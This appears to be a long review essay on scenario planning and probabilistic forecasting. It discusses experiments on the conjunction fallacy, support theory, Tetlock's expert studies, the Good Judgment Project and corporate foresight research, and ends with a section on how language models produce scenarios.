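The professionals rated an invasion followed by a diplomatic break more than three times as likely as their colleagues rated a break for any reason. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people naturally ask how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred. A diplomatic break would be quite likely after an invasion, and this raises their estimate of the chance that both happen. The difference was smaller for oil, perhaps because anyone who imagines a huge fall in oil consumption thinks of high prices without prompting.

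This is good evidence that stories distort professional forecasts, but the forecasters who read about Poland still gave the combined events a probability of about one in two hundred. A story can therefore multiply a probability and still leave it tiny. The comparison also doesn't show which group was further from the truth. Those who saw only the outcome may have overlooked Poland and guessed too low. An advocate of scenarios could fairly say that scenarios are meant to remind people of neglected dangers.

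### Ease of imagining, and some doubts

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Tversky and Kahneman gave students a minute to list seven-letter words. Students listed 6.4 words on average when the words had to end in "-ing", but only 2.9 when the sixth letter had to be "n", even though every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. Other students estimated how many of each kind they would find in four pages of a novel. The median estimate was 13.4 for words ending in "-ing" and 4.7 for words with "n" as the sixth letter.

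A scenario can work like the "-ing" ending, because it helps the reader quickly imagine an outcome she might not have thought of otherwise. Vividness may add to the effect. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, a study of how people estimate the frequency of different causes of death, predicted that they would overestimate dramatic causes such as homicide and underestimate "quiet killers". A planner might similarly give too much weight to a coup and too little to a slow decline in trade.

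Other researchers have questioned how much the conjunction fallacy matters outside the laboratory. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* reports new experiments with the Linda problem in which small incentives made people less likely to commit the fallacy. Letting them consult each other reduced the error much further, especially in groups of three. That is encouraging for workshops, where people discuss scenarios together, but a workshop group usually reads only the long story. The Linda problem shows people both descriptions, so one person who sees the mistake can explain it to the others. A facilitator could give a workshop group a similar comparison by asking how likely the port is to close for any reason, both before and after they read the scenario.

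Some critics think people misread the question, for example by not taking "and" in its logical sense. Wong, Cheng and Feldman tested this in a preregistered replication with 1,032 participants. They found the effect again for Linda and no support for the idea that ambiguous wording caused it. They did not find the effect for another character, James, so not every description that seems to fit will produce it.

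Costello and Watts (2012) propose instead that people follow probability theory but random noise affects their estimates. Noise can raise estimates of small probabilities, because an estimate close to zero has more room to rise than to fall. This could explain some errors without any special weakness for stories. In the Istanbul experiment, though, noise should have raised both estimates, so it could explain the threefold gap only if it affected the longer description much more.

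### Why the parts can add up to more than the whole

Planners usually present several scenarios, which can lead people to give the parts of an event probabilities that add up to more than the probability of the whole. This is called subadditivity. Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed in *Support Theory* that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. For example, "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" covers the same deaths as "death from an accident". People generally judge the longer description more likely because it reminds them of causes the shorter one doesn't mention.

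In this theory, a description's support is the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. If s(A) is the support for A and s(B) is the support for the alternative, B, the person judges the probability of A to be s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B)).

Suppose a planner has four scenarios, exactly one of which must happen, and each has a support of 3 when she considers it in detail. If she considers all four in detail, each gets a probability of 3 ÷ (3 + 9), or 25%. But when she concentrates on one, she may lump the other three together as "something else", with a combined support of 5 instead of 9. The one she is concentrating on then gets 3 ÷ (3 + 5), or 37.5%. If she does this for all four, her probabilities add up to 150%.

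This problem should disappear when there are only two possibilities, such as the port closing or staying open. Tversky and Koehler found that the judged probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. But describing either one in more detail can still make it seem more likely, for example by listing many ways the port could close.

Extra detail doesn't always make an event seem more likely. In an experiment by the psychologist Edward Wisniewski and colleagues, people judged an event less likely when its description spelled out an atypical example. Far-fetched stories about the port could therefore make a closure seem less likely. This fits Schoemaker's finding that writing extreme scenarios narrowed his students' ranges.

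### Tetlock's experts on Canada and Japan

The experiments discussed so far used descriptions of a sentence or two. Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* reports a study closer to a full scenario exercise. Political experts imagined different ways that Canada might break up and different futures for the Japanese economy, and Tetlock compared the probabilities they gave with and without the exercise.

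The economist Bryan Caplan reported on Econlib in 2006 that the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, but that the average expert's probabilities for the possible Canadian outcomes added up to 158% afterwards. Tetlock describes an expert picturing Quebec's secession, then the Maritime provinces clinging to Ontario while Alberta considers joining the United States. As the details build up, he writes, "it becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus". This is very close to what support theory predicts.

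A total above 100% is not always a mistake, because scenarios need not be mutually exclusive (Treasurers Roundtable slides, 2021). Two scenarios that could both happen could each be 60% likely. But Tetlock's experts apparently understood that only one of the outcomes could happen, since their answers had added up to about 100% before the exercise.

Imagining scenarios seems to have done the most harm to the people whose forecasts were usually best. Tetlock divides experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and question all of them. In most of his research, foxes made better forecasts. But according to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, imagining a scenario made foxes raise their estimate of its probability more than hedgehogs did. The effect was also larger for specialists than for people judging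 an unfamiliar subject, and larger for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same. Caplan, too, says that foxes working in their own specialty were most prone to this error. A fox felt obliged to consider the story about Alberta, which a hedgehog with a firm theory of Canadian politics could dismiss.

Caplan adds that the exercise raised the experts' probabilities for events that did not happen. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only one of the outcomes could happen, and an exercise that made all of them seem more likely was bound to raise the probabilities of the others. It matters more whether the exercise made the relative probabilities less accurate, and checking that requires first rescaling them to total 100%.

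The simplest way to do this is to divide each probability by the total. The table shows how this might work for one expert. The individual figures are invented, but the total after the exercise matches Tetlock's average.

| Outcome | Before the exercise | After the exercise | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada stays together | 70% | 79% | 50% |
| Quebec leaves and the rest stays together | 20% | 47% | 30% |
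| Canada breaks up completely | 10% | 32% | 20% |
| **Total** | **100%** | **158%** | **100%** |

Rescaling makes the figures consistent, so the expert can use them to compare options, but it would undo the stories' effect only if the stories had raised every probability in the same proportion. The exercise more than doubled the probabilities of both kinds of breakup and barely changed that of Canada staying together, because there is little to imagine about a country carrying on as before. After rescaling, the expert gives a probability of only 50% to Canada staying together, which is what happened, down from 70% before the exercise.

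Tetlock's experts faced this choice when he showed them that their probabilities didn't add up. LeCompte reports that hedgehogs tended to return to their original estimates, while foxes moved towards the proportions the exercise produced, as in the last column. There was limited evidence that the exercise made forecasts less accurate, especially those of foxes. But returning to the original estimate can also be a mistake, since the expert may have discovered a real danger during the exercise. She needs a reason to change her estimate other than having spent an hour imagining the outcome.

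Experts tend to remember their old forecasts as more accurate than they were. In Tetlock's research, scenario exercises about how things had looked at the time also partly corrected these memories. But when experts imagined alternative histories, their probabilities again added up to well over 100%.

### A randomised trial of scenario training

The best evidence that learning to use scenarios can improve forecasts comes from a later project that Tetlock helped to design, the Good Judgment Project. It was one of five university groups that competed to forecast world events in a tournament that an American intelligence research agency began in 2011. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments that the group ran.

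In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. The researchers also randomly assigned people to work alone, alone but able to see others' forecasts, or in teams. Their analysis covered 85 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012.

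Scenario training taught people to think of more possible futures and to use decision trees, which are diagrams of how events could branch. It also warned them not to predict too much change. When exactly one of several outcomes must happen, it warned them not to give those outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%, which is the mistake Tetlock's experts had made. Probability training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average estimates from different sources, and to watch for biases such as overconfidence.

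The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. Each outcome counts as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance of happening and a 10% chance of not happening. If it happens, her score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)², or 0.02. If it doesn't, her score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)², or 1.62. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2. The invented expert on Canada would have scored 0.14 before the exercise and 0.38 after rescaling.

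Forecasters with scenario training were more accurate than those with no training, but less accurate than those with probability training.

| Forecasters and training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, scenario training | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| In teams, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
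| In teams, scenario training | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| In teams, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Scenario training seems to have helped most at the start. By the middle weeks, its average advantage over no training had disappeared, both for people working alone and for teams. This may be because thinking of more futures is most useful when a question is new and there is little news about it, but Mellers and colleagues did not test that explanation. Training also improved calibration, although all three groups remained overconfident. Most of the experiments on confidence had less favorable results for scenarios.

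The advantage of probability training over scenario training is less certain. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, analysed all four years of the tournament and counted only people who had attempted more than 30 questions in a year. They found that in the first year scenario training improved scores by 11% and probability training by 10%, which was not a significant difference. In both analyses, people with scenario training did better than people with no training.

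From the second year, the project combined the two courses, so the later results can't show what scenarios contributed. Over the four years, training of less than an hour improved accuracy by 6% to 11%. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could mark which principles from the training they had used for each forecast. Forecasts based on comparisons with similar past events were more accurate, but the forecasters chose which principles to use, so the comparisons may not have caused the improvement.

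The tournament and the Canadian exercise don't contradict each other. The tournament's forecasters learned a general method and were warned about misusing it, while Tetlock's experts immersed themselves in stories about one country. Most tournament questions also had only two possible outcomes and asked for a single probability, so forecasters had little chance to give probabilities that added up to 158%. The questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, much less time than most scenarios cover. No group learned to write scenarios without the warnings, so the stories themselves may have contributed little to the improvement. People who use scenarios should probably also learn to check their probabilities.

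### Can planners do without probabilities?

Practitioners who avoid probabilities would say that these experiments miss the point. According to Tetlock and Scoblic's *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (2021), these practitioners think there are too many possible futures to put odds on.

But people act on scenarios even when no probabilities are attached, and fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* argues that every policy and strategy is a claim about how the future will go. Suppose the shipping company can spend $2 million a year to rent a berth in a neighbouring country that would save it $20 million if the usual port closed. On average, renting pays off only if the chance of a closure that year is above 2 ÷ 20, or 10%. Whether or not a manager rents the berth, the choice implies a view on whether the chance is above 10%, even if the manager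 has never mentioned a probability.

The decision doesn't show exactly how likely the manager thinks a closure is. If losing $20 million would bankrupt the company, she might sensibly rent the berth even if she put the chance of closure at 5%, just as people buy insurance that costs more than they expect to get back. But she still has to think closure is likely enough to justify the rent. If she never states a probability, she can't tell whether a well-written story has changed her estimate.

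Robust options offer planners a better defence, because managers can choose one without deciding which scenario is most likely. They still need some idea of the odds if a riskier option would earn much more in most of the scenarios and fail in only one. Planners also judge likelihood when they choose the scenarios, since they leave out countless futures they consider too improbable to prepare for. Peter Scoblic has worked with Tetlock on combining scenarios and forecasts. In an interview, Mechanical Dolphin's *The Only Winning Move* (2020), he criticises some forecasters for being too sure that they can model the future, and some scenario planners for treating it as so open that nothing about it can be known.

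Planners also worry that managers will ignore anything with a low probability. One of the tournament's questions, which Mellers and colleagues give as an example of a hard one, shows why. In September 2011, forecasters estimated the chance that a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly how often such clashes had occurred in past four-month periods, and lowered their estimates as time passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer.

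Trained teams averaged a score of 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 for untrained people working alone. Constant forecasts of about 15% and 19%, respectively, would have earned the same scores. Neither forecast was necessarily bad, because events with a 15% chance should happen about one time in seven. By the same reasoning, a 15% chance that the port will close is high enough to take seriously, and it would justify renting the berth.

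Planners have a stronger case about the distant future. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, says that hardly anyone forecasts political events five years ahead noticeably better than chance. Prospects are better for things that change slowly. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, found that experts had an edge on some long-range questions but not others, and that accuracy fell faster on topics where expertise had not helped with shorter-range forecasts. A precise probability for a scenario set twenty years from now would therefore be mostly guesswork. The manager deciding about the berth only has to judge whether the chance of a closure next year is clearly above or below 10%.

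Scoblic and Tetlock have proposed a compromise, described in Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020). They argue that scenarios often give "too panoramic a view of the future to be useful", while forecasts give too narrow a glimpse. Planners would still write contrasting scenarios and choose early signs of each, but they would also ask forecasters how probable these "signposts" are. The forecasts can be scored within months, though how much a signpost indicates about the distant future remains a matter of judgment.

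For the shipping company, the drought and the price of bread would be obvious signposts. If the harvest failed and bread prices then doubled, four of the six steps would remain, and the probability of the whole story would rise from 26% to 41%.

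## Do people and organisations decide better after a scenario exercise?

If the port has a 15% chance of closing in any given year, the shipping company is right to rent the spare berth. But in most years the port will stay open and the company will get nothing for its money. The chance of ten years passing without a closure is about one in five (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20). After ten such years, a new finance director may have cancelled the lease, and a rival that never rented a berth will look better run.

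Because luck affects outcomes, a single outcome doesn't prove whether a decision was good or bad. Luck would even out over hundreds of similar decisions, but a company decides where to build a refinery or whether to buy a competitor only a few times in a generation. Researchers who want to know whether scenarios improve decisions therefore usually measure something other than outcomes. In experiments, they check whether irrelevant wording sways people less or whether people choose options that would work well in many possible futures, or they ask people how well they decided. In studies of firms, however, they compare the later results of companies that plan ahead with those of companies that don't.

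### Resisting the way a choice is worded

Suppose a factory with 600 jobs is in trouble. Under one plan, 200 jobs will survive. Under the other, there is a one in three chance that all 600 will survive and a two in three chance that none will. Tversky and Kahneman posed a problem like this about a disease. Most people preferred the certain plan when the options were described in terms of lives saved, and the gamble when they were described in terms of lives lost. Saving 200 out of 600 is the same as losing 400, so the wording should make no difference. Psychologists call this effect of wording on people's choices the framing bias.

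Researchers can measure framing bias without knowing which plan is better or waiting for the outcome. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) describes an experiment with 252 graduate management students in which scenario planning reduced this bias and had a more positive effect on decision quality than traditional strategic planning tools. Comparing it with other tools is useful because any structured exercise might make students more careful, which a comparison with students who did no exercise would not reveal. But, as Phadnis and colleagues point out, the measure of decision quality was the students' own report.

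The framing result is the more convincing of the two, but it shows only that the students' choices became more consistent. A student who would take the gamble under either wording shows no framing bias, even if the gamble is a bad choice.

Wording can also affect the scenarios themselves. Crawford's thesis, which reviewed the experiments on overconfidence, also reports her own experiments on people doing parts of the intuitive-logics procedure. She wrote short briefings about organisations such as a local zoo and a confectionery company, each in a high-threat and a low-threat version. She tested how participants came up with ideas, linked causes to effects, and judged each driver's importance and predictability. Even very small changes in the information biased participants' thinking on several of these tasks. The experiments lacked control conditions, which Crawford lists as a limitation,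 so they can't show whether people would have been any less biased without the scenario procedure.

These findings are compatible with Meissner and Wulf's. Working through several futures may make people less swayed by how the final choice is worded, but the wording of the briefing still shapes which futures they work through. Whoever writes a workshop's briefing probably influences the result more than the participants realise.

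### Choosing options that survive the worst case

The most direct test of whether scenarios lead people to robust options is an experiment on managing a fishery. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend a strategy that had to meet several objectives under great uncertainty. All participants used software that encouraged them to explore many options, but it showed some of them the future as scenarios and others as forecasts.

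The two groups explored the options in much the same way but made different choices. People with scenarios were significantly more likely to choose strategies that performed well across the whole range of uncertainty. Gong and colleagues attribute this largely to the scenario group's attention to the worst futures. The result is better evidence than a rating of decision quality, because participants chose a strategy and the researchers could check how each one performed in each future. The comparison group also had a serious alternative to scenarios.

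It is harder to tell whether the robust choices were better. The table shows invented annual profits for a fishery that must choose between a low and a high quota.

| | Fish stock stays healthy | Fish stock collapses |
|---|---|---|
| **Low quota** | $6 million | $4 million |
| **High quota** | $9 million | –$6 million |

The low quota is the robust option. It earns $3 million less than the high quota if the stock stays healthy and $10 million more if the stock collapses, so it earns more on average only if the chance of collapse is above 3 ÷ 13, or about 23%. If the chance is 5%, the low quota earns an average of $5.9 million a year and the high quota $8.25 million, so the added safety costs the fishery $2.35 million a year. That might still be sensible if a single collapse would ruin the town, but the people who live there should know the cost.

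Attention to worst cases could therefore correct a mistake or cause one. People who work from a forecast may treat it as certain and forget about collapse, so scenarios can remind them of a real danger. But vivid stories also make unlikely events seem more likely, as Tetlock's experts on Canada showed, and a manager who has just read about a ruined fishery may give that outcome too much weight. Gong and colleagues' result fits either explanation. Similarly, the transport experts who moved towards flexible investments after their workshop may have corrected a mistake or paid too much for flexibility.

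In the 2026 special issue on scenario planning edited by Chermack and colleagues, Smit and Moraitis propose putting a value on flexibility with "option games", which combine scenarios with real options analysis and game theory. Real options analysis estimates the value of being able to wait, expand or stop later. Game theory is used to work out how rivals would respond, since a competitor may move first while a company waits. Smit and Moraitis apply the method to an airport that could expand in stages and to a mining company considering an acquisition. These are demonstrations, so they don't show that managers who use the method make better choices. But the method requires managers to compare the cost of keeping their options open with the benefit, a step that a scenario workshop can easily skip.

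### Asking people how well they decided

Many studies rely on participants' opinions of their own decisions. In *The Effects of Scenarios on Decision-Making Quality in Early Design*, Parolin, McAloone and Pigosso (2023) gave 11 employees of a manufacturing company and 36 engineering students ten minutes to choose between two designs for a product. Reports on the designs gave figures for costs, expected sales and carbon footprint, which forced a trade-off between profit and the environment. Participants then rated their agreement with 16 statements, such as "I understood the context of the decision I was being asked to make", from 0 to 4.

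Everyone then chose between two new designs and answered the questionnaire again. This time, 28 people also saw how each design would do in two future scenarios, while the other 19 received the same kind of report as before. Parolin and colleagues grouped the statements into seven good practices, such as considering uncertainty and having clear criteria. On six of the seven, the group with scenarios did better than the other group, relative to where each had started. The differences were all small, and none was statistically significant.

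The statement about understanding the context showed the largest difference. Agreement with it rose by 0.11 points among people who saw scenarios and fell by 0.42 among those who didn't, so most of the gap came from the second group. By the paper's calculation, a gap this large would appear by chance about 6% of the time if scenarios had no effect, although the published averages and spreads suggest closer to 10%. With 16 statements, at least one gap this large is quite likely to appear by chance.

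Another statement shows how noisy the answers were. Agreement with "I received training in the science of decision making" rose in the group without scenarios and fell in the group with them, a difference of 0.35 points. The experiment included no such training between the two questionnaires, yet this difference is larger than five of the six improvements the paper reports for scenarios. The students could also talk freely within their groups before they answered, so similar answers from several students may reflect one conversation.

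Parolin and colleagues' results are close to no evidence either way, because a study this small could easily miss a modest benefit, though they call them initial evidence in favour of scenarios. The only practice that got worse was considering alternative solutions, perhaps because people with scenarios had more to read in the same ten minutes. Scenarios could plausibly cause the same problem in real companies, where managers also run out of time.

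Studies inside organisations have similar problems. According to Parolin and colleagues, an earlier study of four companies by Bodin, Chermack and Coons found that people who took part in scenario planning became less spontaneous in their decisions, more intuitive and more dependent on other people. It is hard to say whether these changes are an improvement. *The effects of scenario planning on perceptions of organizational agility* reports a comparison in which scenario planning made no significant difference to participants' perceptions of their organisation's agility.

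*Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention* (Balarezo and Nielsen, 2017) reviews 137 articles, including several more studies of this kind. In one, which had only nine participants, they thought that their organisation learned more after a scenario exercise. In a larger study, 129 people in eight organisations reported more of a learning culture afterwards. Neither study tested whether anyone had learned anything. A third study, of 129 people in ten firms, found mild signs that scenario work changed how they thought, but it had no control group and left little time between its two surveys.

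Participants' high ratings of a scenario exercise are poor evidence that it improved their decisions. People who have given up a day or two for a workshop have a reason to say that it helped, and they may be wrong even without that motive. Students in Goodwin's study rated scenarios highly for usefulness in forecasting, although those who had scenarios made worse forecasts. Self-ratings do have some use, since managers who think an exercise was a waste of time probably won't act on it.

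### Do firms that look ahead do better?

Advocates often point to particular successes. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes how managers at the delivery company UPS considered four scenarios when planning strategy. One scenario, "Brave New World", described a deregulated, globalised market, and according to the article, it convinced them to invest in retail locations through an acquisition. As with Shell, nobody knows what UPS would have done without the scenario. The article also calls evidence of scenario planning's effect on executives' judgment "almost nonexistent".

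Comparing many firms should give better evidence than a single success, but Balarezo and Nielsen found only two studies that tested whether scenario planning is associated with better company performance. In one, Visser and Chermack interviewed senior managers at nine companies and found some evidence that scenarios had helped. But the companies used the method so differently that they are hard to compare, and the managers were judging their own work.

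Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) studied firms in two British industries. According to Phadnis and colleagues, firms that used scenario planning grew faster, earned a higher return on capital and were more profitable. Balarezo and Nielsen describe the study's support for scenario planning as mild. They note that the sample was small, that other influences were not controlled for, and that firms using scenario planning did worse on some non-financial measures.

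Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret. A profitable firm can afford a planning department and can spare its managers for a few days, while a firm short of cash has other priorities. If stronger firms are more likely to use scenarios, scenario users will have better results even if the scenarios have no effect. Phadnis and colleagues make this objection to the British study. To answer it, researchers need to know how the firms were performing before they used scenarios, and follow them for several years.

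### A seven-year study of foresight

In *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, Rohrbeck and Kum (2018) surveyed large European multinationals in autumn 2008 and looked up their financial results for 2015. They studied corporate foresight, which covers everything a firm does to notice change early and prepare for it, including scouting for new technologies and trying out new products. They mention scenario analysis as one method, but none of their 45 survey questions was about whether a firm uses scenarios, so a firm could get the highest score without ever having written one.

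Rohrbeck and Kum used 35 of the questions to measure how developed a firm's foresight was, and the other ten to measure how much foresight it needed, given how complex and changeable its surroundings were. They converted each measure to a level from 1 to 4 and compared the two. They called a firm "vigilant" if the levels matched, "neurotic" if it had more foresight than it needed, "vulnerable" if it fell one level short, and "in danger" if it fell further short. In 2008, 36% of the firms were vigilant, 16% were neurotic and 48% had too little foresight.

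Vigilant firms did much better by 2015. They made up 63% of the firms with the best profits for their industry, but only 24% of those with the worst. Their average profitability was 16%, compared with 12% overall, which is the basis for the paper's headline figure of 33% higher profitability. Their market value had grown by 75% since 2008, compared with 25% for the whole sample, a difference the paper describes as 200% additional growth.

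Rohrbeck and Kum also found that the most profitable firms in 2008 were, on average, less well prepared than the least profitable. They suggest that successful firms had seen little need to prepare. This weakens the objection that successful firms simply do more planning, because prosperity in 2008 can't easily explain why the prepared firms did well later.

But because the firms with the worst profits in 2008 were better prepared on average, there is another problem with their analysis of which firms moved up or down. They sorted firms into the top 20% of their industry, the bottom 20% and the middle, and found that 40% of vigilant firms had moved up at least one group by 2015, compared with only 9% of the other firms. Firms couldn't rise from the top group or fall from the bottom one, and unusually good or bad profits tend to drift back towards the average. Some of the rise among vigilant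 firms would therefore probably have happened anyway. But drifting back towards the average would only take them to the middle, so it can't explain why so many of them ended up at the top.

A more serious problem is that the study's measure of preparedness combines a firm's foresight with its need for foresight. If two firms both have level 2 foresight, the one in a calm market that needs only level 2 is rated vigilant, while the one in a turbulent market that needs level 4 is rated in danger. The first firm may later be more profitable just because its market is calmer. All five of the paper's tests use this combined score, so they can't separate the benefit of foresight from the benefit of not needing much. Comparing firms within the same industry helps, but two firms in one industry can face very different conditions. The timing of the survey, in autumn 2008 during a financial crisis,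 makes this worse. Firms reported how strongly financial markets affected them, and a strong effect counted as a greater need for foresight.

Missing firms could also bias the results. Rohrbeck and Kum invited 467 firms and 135 took part, but 52 of those gave incomplete or inconsistent answers. Of the remaining 83, the researchers found profit figures for 70, and only 42 were listed on a stock exchange and so had a market value to measure. Firms that failed or were bought between 2008 and 2015 would be hard to find in a financial database. The results overstate the benefit if many of the missing firms had been vigilant, but may understate it if many had been in danger.

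The researchers treated any gap of more than 15% as significant, without calculating how easily it could have arisen by chance. They did not control for research spending, investment or ownership, though they list these controls as improvements for a future study. To explain the results, they examined individual firms, such as a car maker whose scouts in Silicon Valley and Asia studied what young customers wanted. But they deliberately chose firms that fitted the expected pattern. They could have learned more from a vigilant firm that lost ground, or a badly prepared one that prospered.

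This is still the most informative study of firms' results, because it measured preparation seven years before performance. The study makes it somewhat more believable that firms gain from looking ahead, but it provides very little evidence on whether scenarios are a good way to do so.

### Scenarios that leaders rejected

In the 2026 special issue, González and Heracleous studied how NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston used its scenarios, and Chermack and colleagues summarise the study. In 2005, the centre's new director asked for a twenty-year strategy. The planning office chose a team of unconventional thinkers from outside the centre's leadership, who wrote three scenarios. In the first, the centre concentrated on managing programmes, in the second it concentrated on excellent operations, and in the third it became an "integrator" that linked NASA with private companies and other countries'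 space agencies.

The centre's leaders rejected the scenarios at a retreat in 2006. Many thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic and preferred to assume that the centre would remain dominant. They wrote alternatives that focused on where astronauts would go next, as the centre's strategies traditionally had. Yet discussions during and after the retreat began to take up the integrator idea. The centre later formed alliances with outside partners, appointed a chief technologist and started new innovation programmes, and its staff adopted some of the language of the scenarios.

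A survey at the end of the retreat would probably have recorded a failure, which is a good reason not to judge scenario exercises too soon. The leaders were also wrong about commercial spaceflight, since private companies now carry astronauts to the International Space Station. But it is hard to know how much the scenarios influenced what the centre did next. In 2006, NASA also began paying private companies to develop spacecraft to deliver cargo to the station, which would have pushed the centre towards partnerships anyway. The study also relies on the experience of a researcher who had spent more than three decades at NASA. An insider can notice when someone uses a phrase from a scenario in a meeting years later, but may also be inclined to see the scenarios as the cause of the centre's later decisions.

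The other organisational study in the special issue is less encouraging. Wade and colleagues examined the public reports of 24 large Australian companies in six sectors exposed to climate change. Most of the companies gave little detail about how they built their climate scenarios, what they assumed, or how the results affected their strategy. Only some described concrete changes to their investments, business models or risk management. Wade and colleagues conclude that many companies treat the scenarios as a "box-ticking" exercise for the sake of disclosure.

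The companies also used such different temperature projections and data that investors would struggle to compare them, and a company could choose scenarios that made it look good. Some left much of the work to outside consultants, so their managers may have learned little. But public reports are an imperfect guide to what happens inside a company. A firm might hide a change of strategy from its competitors, or describe a decision it had already made as the result of scenario work.

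Firms that choose to use scenarios probably have managers who want to learn from them, so their results may show the method at its best. The Australian study covers scenario work that companies do to meet reporting requirements, and much of it seems to have little effect on decisions. A regulator that requires companies to publish scenarios shouldn't expect the benefits that enthusiasts report. It might get more useful information by asking each company which decision the scenarios changed, and accepting "none" as an answer.

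### When do scenario exercises work?

Reviewers broadly agree that the evidence is thin. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* describes a literature full of apparent success stories that are "extremely weak from a scientific standpoint". Balarezo and Nielsen conclude that the evidence does not show that companies that use scenario planning perform better. Gökmen's review, *Scenario Planning Effectiveness, Creativity and the Shipping Industry* (2022), is more favourable. It finds evidence for several of the benefits that advocates claim, but also finds undesirable effects on users, and concludes that scenario planning may not suit everyone or every situation.

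Balarezo and Nielsen collect conditions that seem to make a scenario exercise more likely to succeed. It needs the support of senior people, a purpose that everyone understands, and enough time and money. Participants must be able to disagree with powerful colleagues, who may otherwise steer the scenarios towards their own plans or remove anything politically awkward. Someone also has to connect the scenarios to actual decisions. Most of the failures Van der Heijden saw came when firms tried to get a strategy from a one-off exercise. Shell needed years and many attempts before scenarios had much effect there.

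Scenarios are often too conventional to change anyone's mind. Balarezo and Nielsen describe a comparison of 13 scenario studies on Russia's future, nearly all of which offered the same few futures, such as a best case, a worst case and a continuation of the present. Another review found that only half of 22 scenario studies included any sharp break with the past. Managers can work carefully through such scenarios without finding anything they had not already planned for.

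Most of these conditions come from case studies by researchers who already knew the outcome. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* (Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2008) goes further than most by comparing a success with a failure that Hodgkinson and Wright had reported in 2002. But any two organisations differ in many ways, and Hodgkinson and Wright thought their exercise might have come too early for a firm in a slow-moving industry. Senior support is also difficult to judge in hindsight, because executives tend to remember having backed whatever succeeded. It isn't clear, for example, whether the exercise at NASA had senior support. The director had asked for a long-term strategy, but most of the leaders then rejected the scenarios, and some of the ideas seem to have spread anyway.

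Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, argue that researchers should ask how an exercise works and for whom. They borrow the example of security cameras in car parks. A camera reduces theft if thieves are afraid of being caught, or if the sign about it reminds drivers to lock their cars, so it might do little where thieves don't notice it and drivers already lock up. Similarly, a scenario about a port closure could change the plans of a manager who has never thought about one, and do nothing for a colleague who worries about it every week. An average over both managers would hide the benefit to the first. This is a sensible way to design a study, but Frith and Tapinos start by asking how scenario planning works rather than whether it does, and the answer is useful only if it does work.

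The experiments with the best controls have mostly used students or other people with nothing at stake in the decision. They are also short. Parolin's participants had ten minutes and the transport experts' workshops lasted a day, while advocates say the main benefits appear over years. The long studies follow real organisations but have no comparison group. A company with forty regional offices could run a better study by drawing lots to decide which twenty hold scenario exercises this year and which twenty wait until next year. Before the draw, every office would write down its main investment plans and the reasons for them. A year later, people who didn't know which offices had held the exercises could judge how much the plans had changed, whether the changes made sense given what was known at the time, and what they had cost.

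## How do language models and other programs produce scenarios?

Planners can use software to produce scenarios in four main ways. They can ask a language model for several scenarios in one prompt, or split the work into stages and give each stage to a model. They can have models play the governments and companies involved, and write up what happens. Or they can use a formal engine, a program that works through every sequence of events its rules allow. A formal engine doesn't need a language model, but it can use one to supply its inputs or turn its output into prose.

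### One prompt, several stories

*Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) contains an early example, from a model now long out of date. The researchers asked it for three events that could make business schools obsolete. Its answers were that AI might offer more personal teaching, that employers might care more about practical skills, and that students might prefer short online courses to degrees. The researchers thought these ideas reasonable and noted that they matched some of the industry's best-known concerns. The ideas are therefore of limited use to a dean, who would already have heard all three.

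Two officials at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, used a longer version when they had only minutes to write scenarios for strategy meetings. OECD's *Instant Scenarios* sets out their seven prompts. In the first, the user describes her organisation, the people and bodies it deals with, and wider factors it can't control, such as elections. In the next three, she asks the model to list the organisation's main objectives and the changes that could upset them, and she corrects each list before going on. In the fifth, she asks for "four contrasting, coherent story-scenarios" with catchy names. In the last two, she asks the model to list the questions each story raises for today's strategy and to put everything in a table.

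The officials had already used half their time working out what to put in the first prompt. That was probably worthwhile, because a model given a broad subject can miss many dangers that the prompt doesn't name. In *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), another older study, researchers gave GPT-4 ten broad themes about AI's effects on the media and asked ten times for scenarios on each. Except on trustworthiness, the model failed to cover the specific types of impact on their list. When the researchers then named each of the 50 types in the prompt, they still rejected 33 of the 150 pairs of scenarios it wrote.

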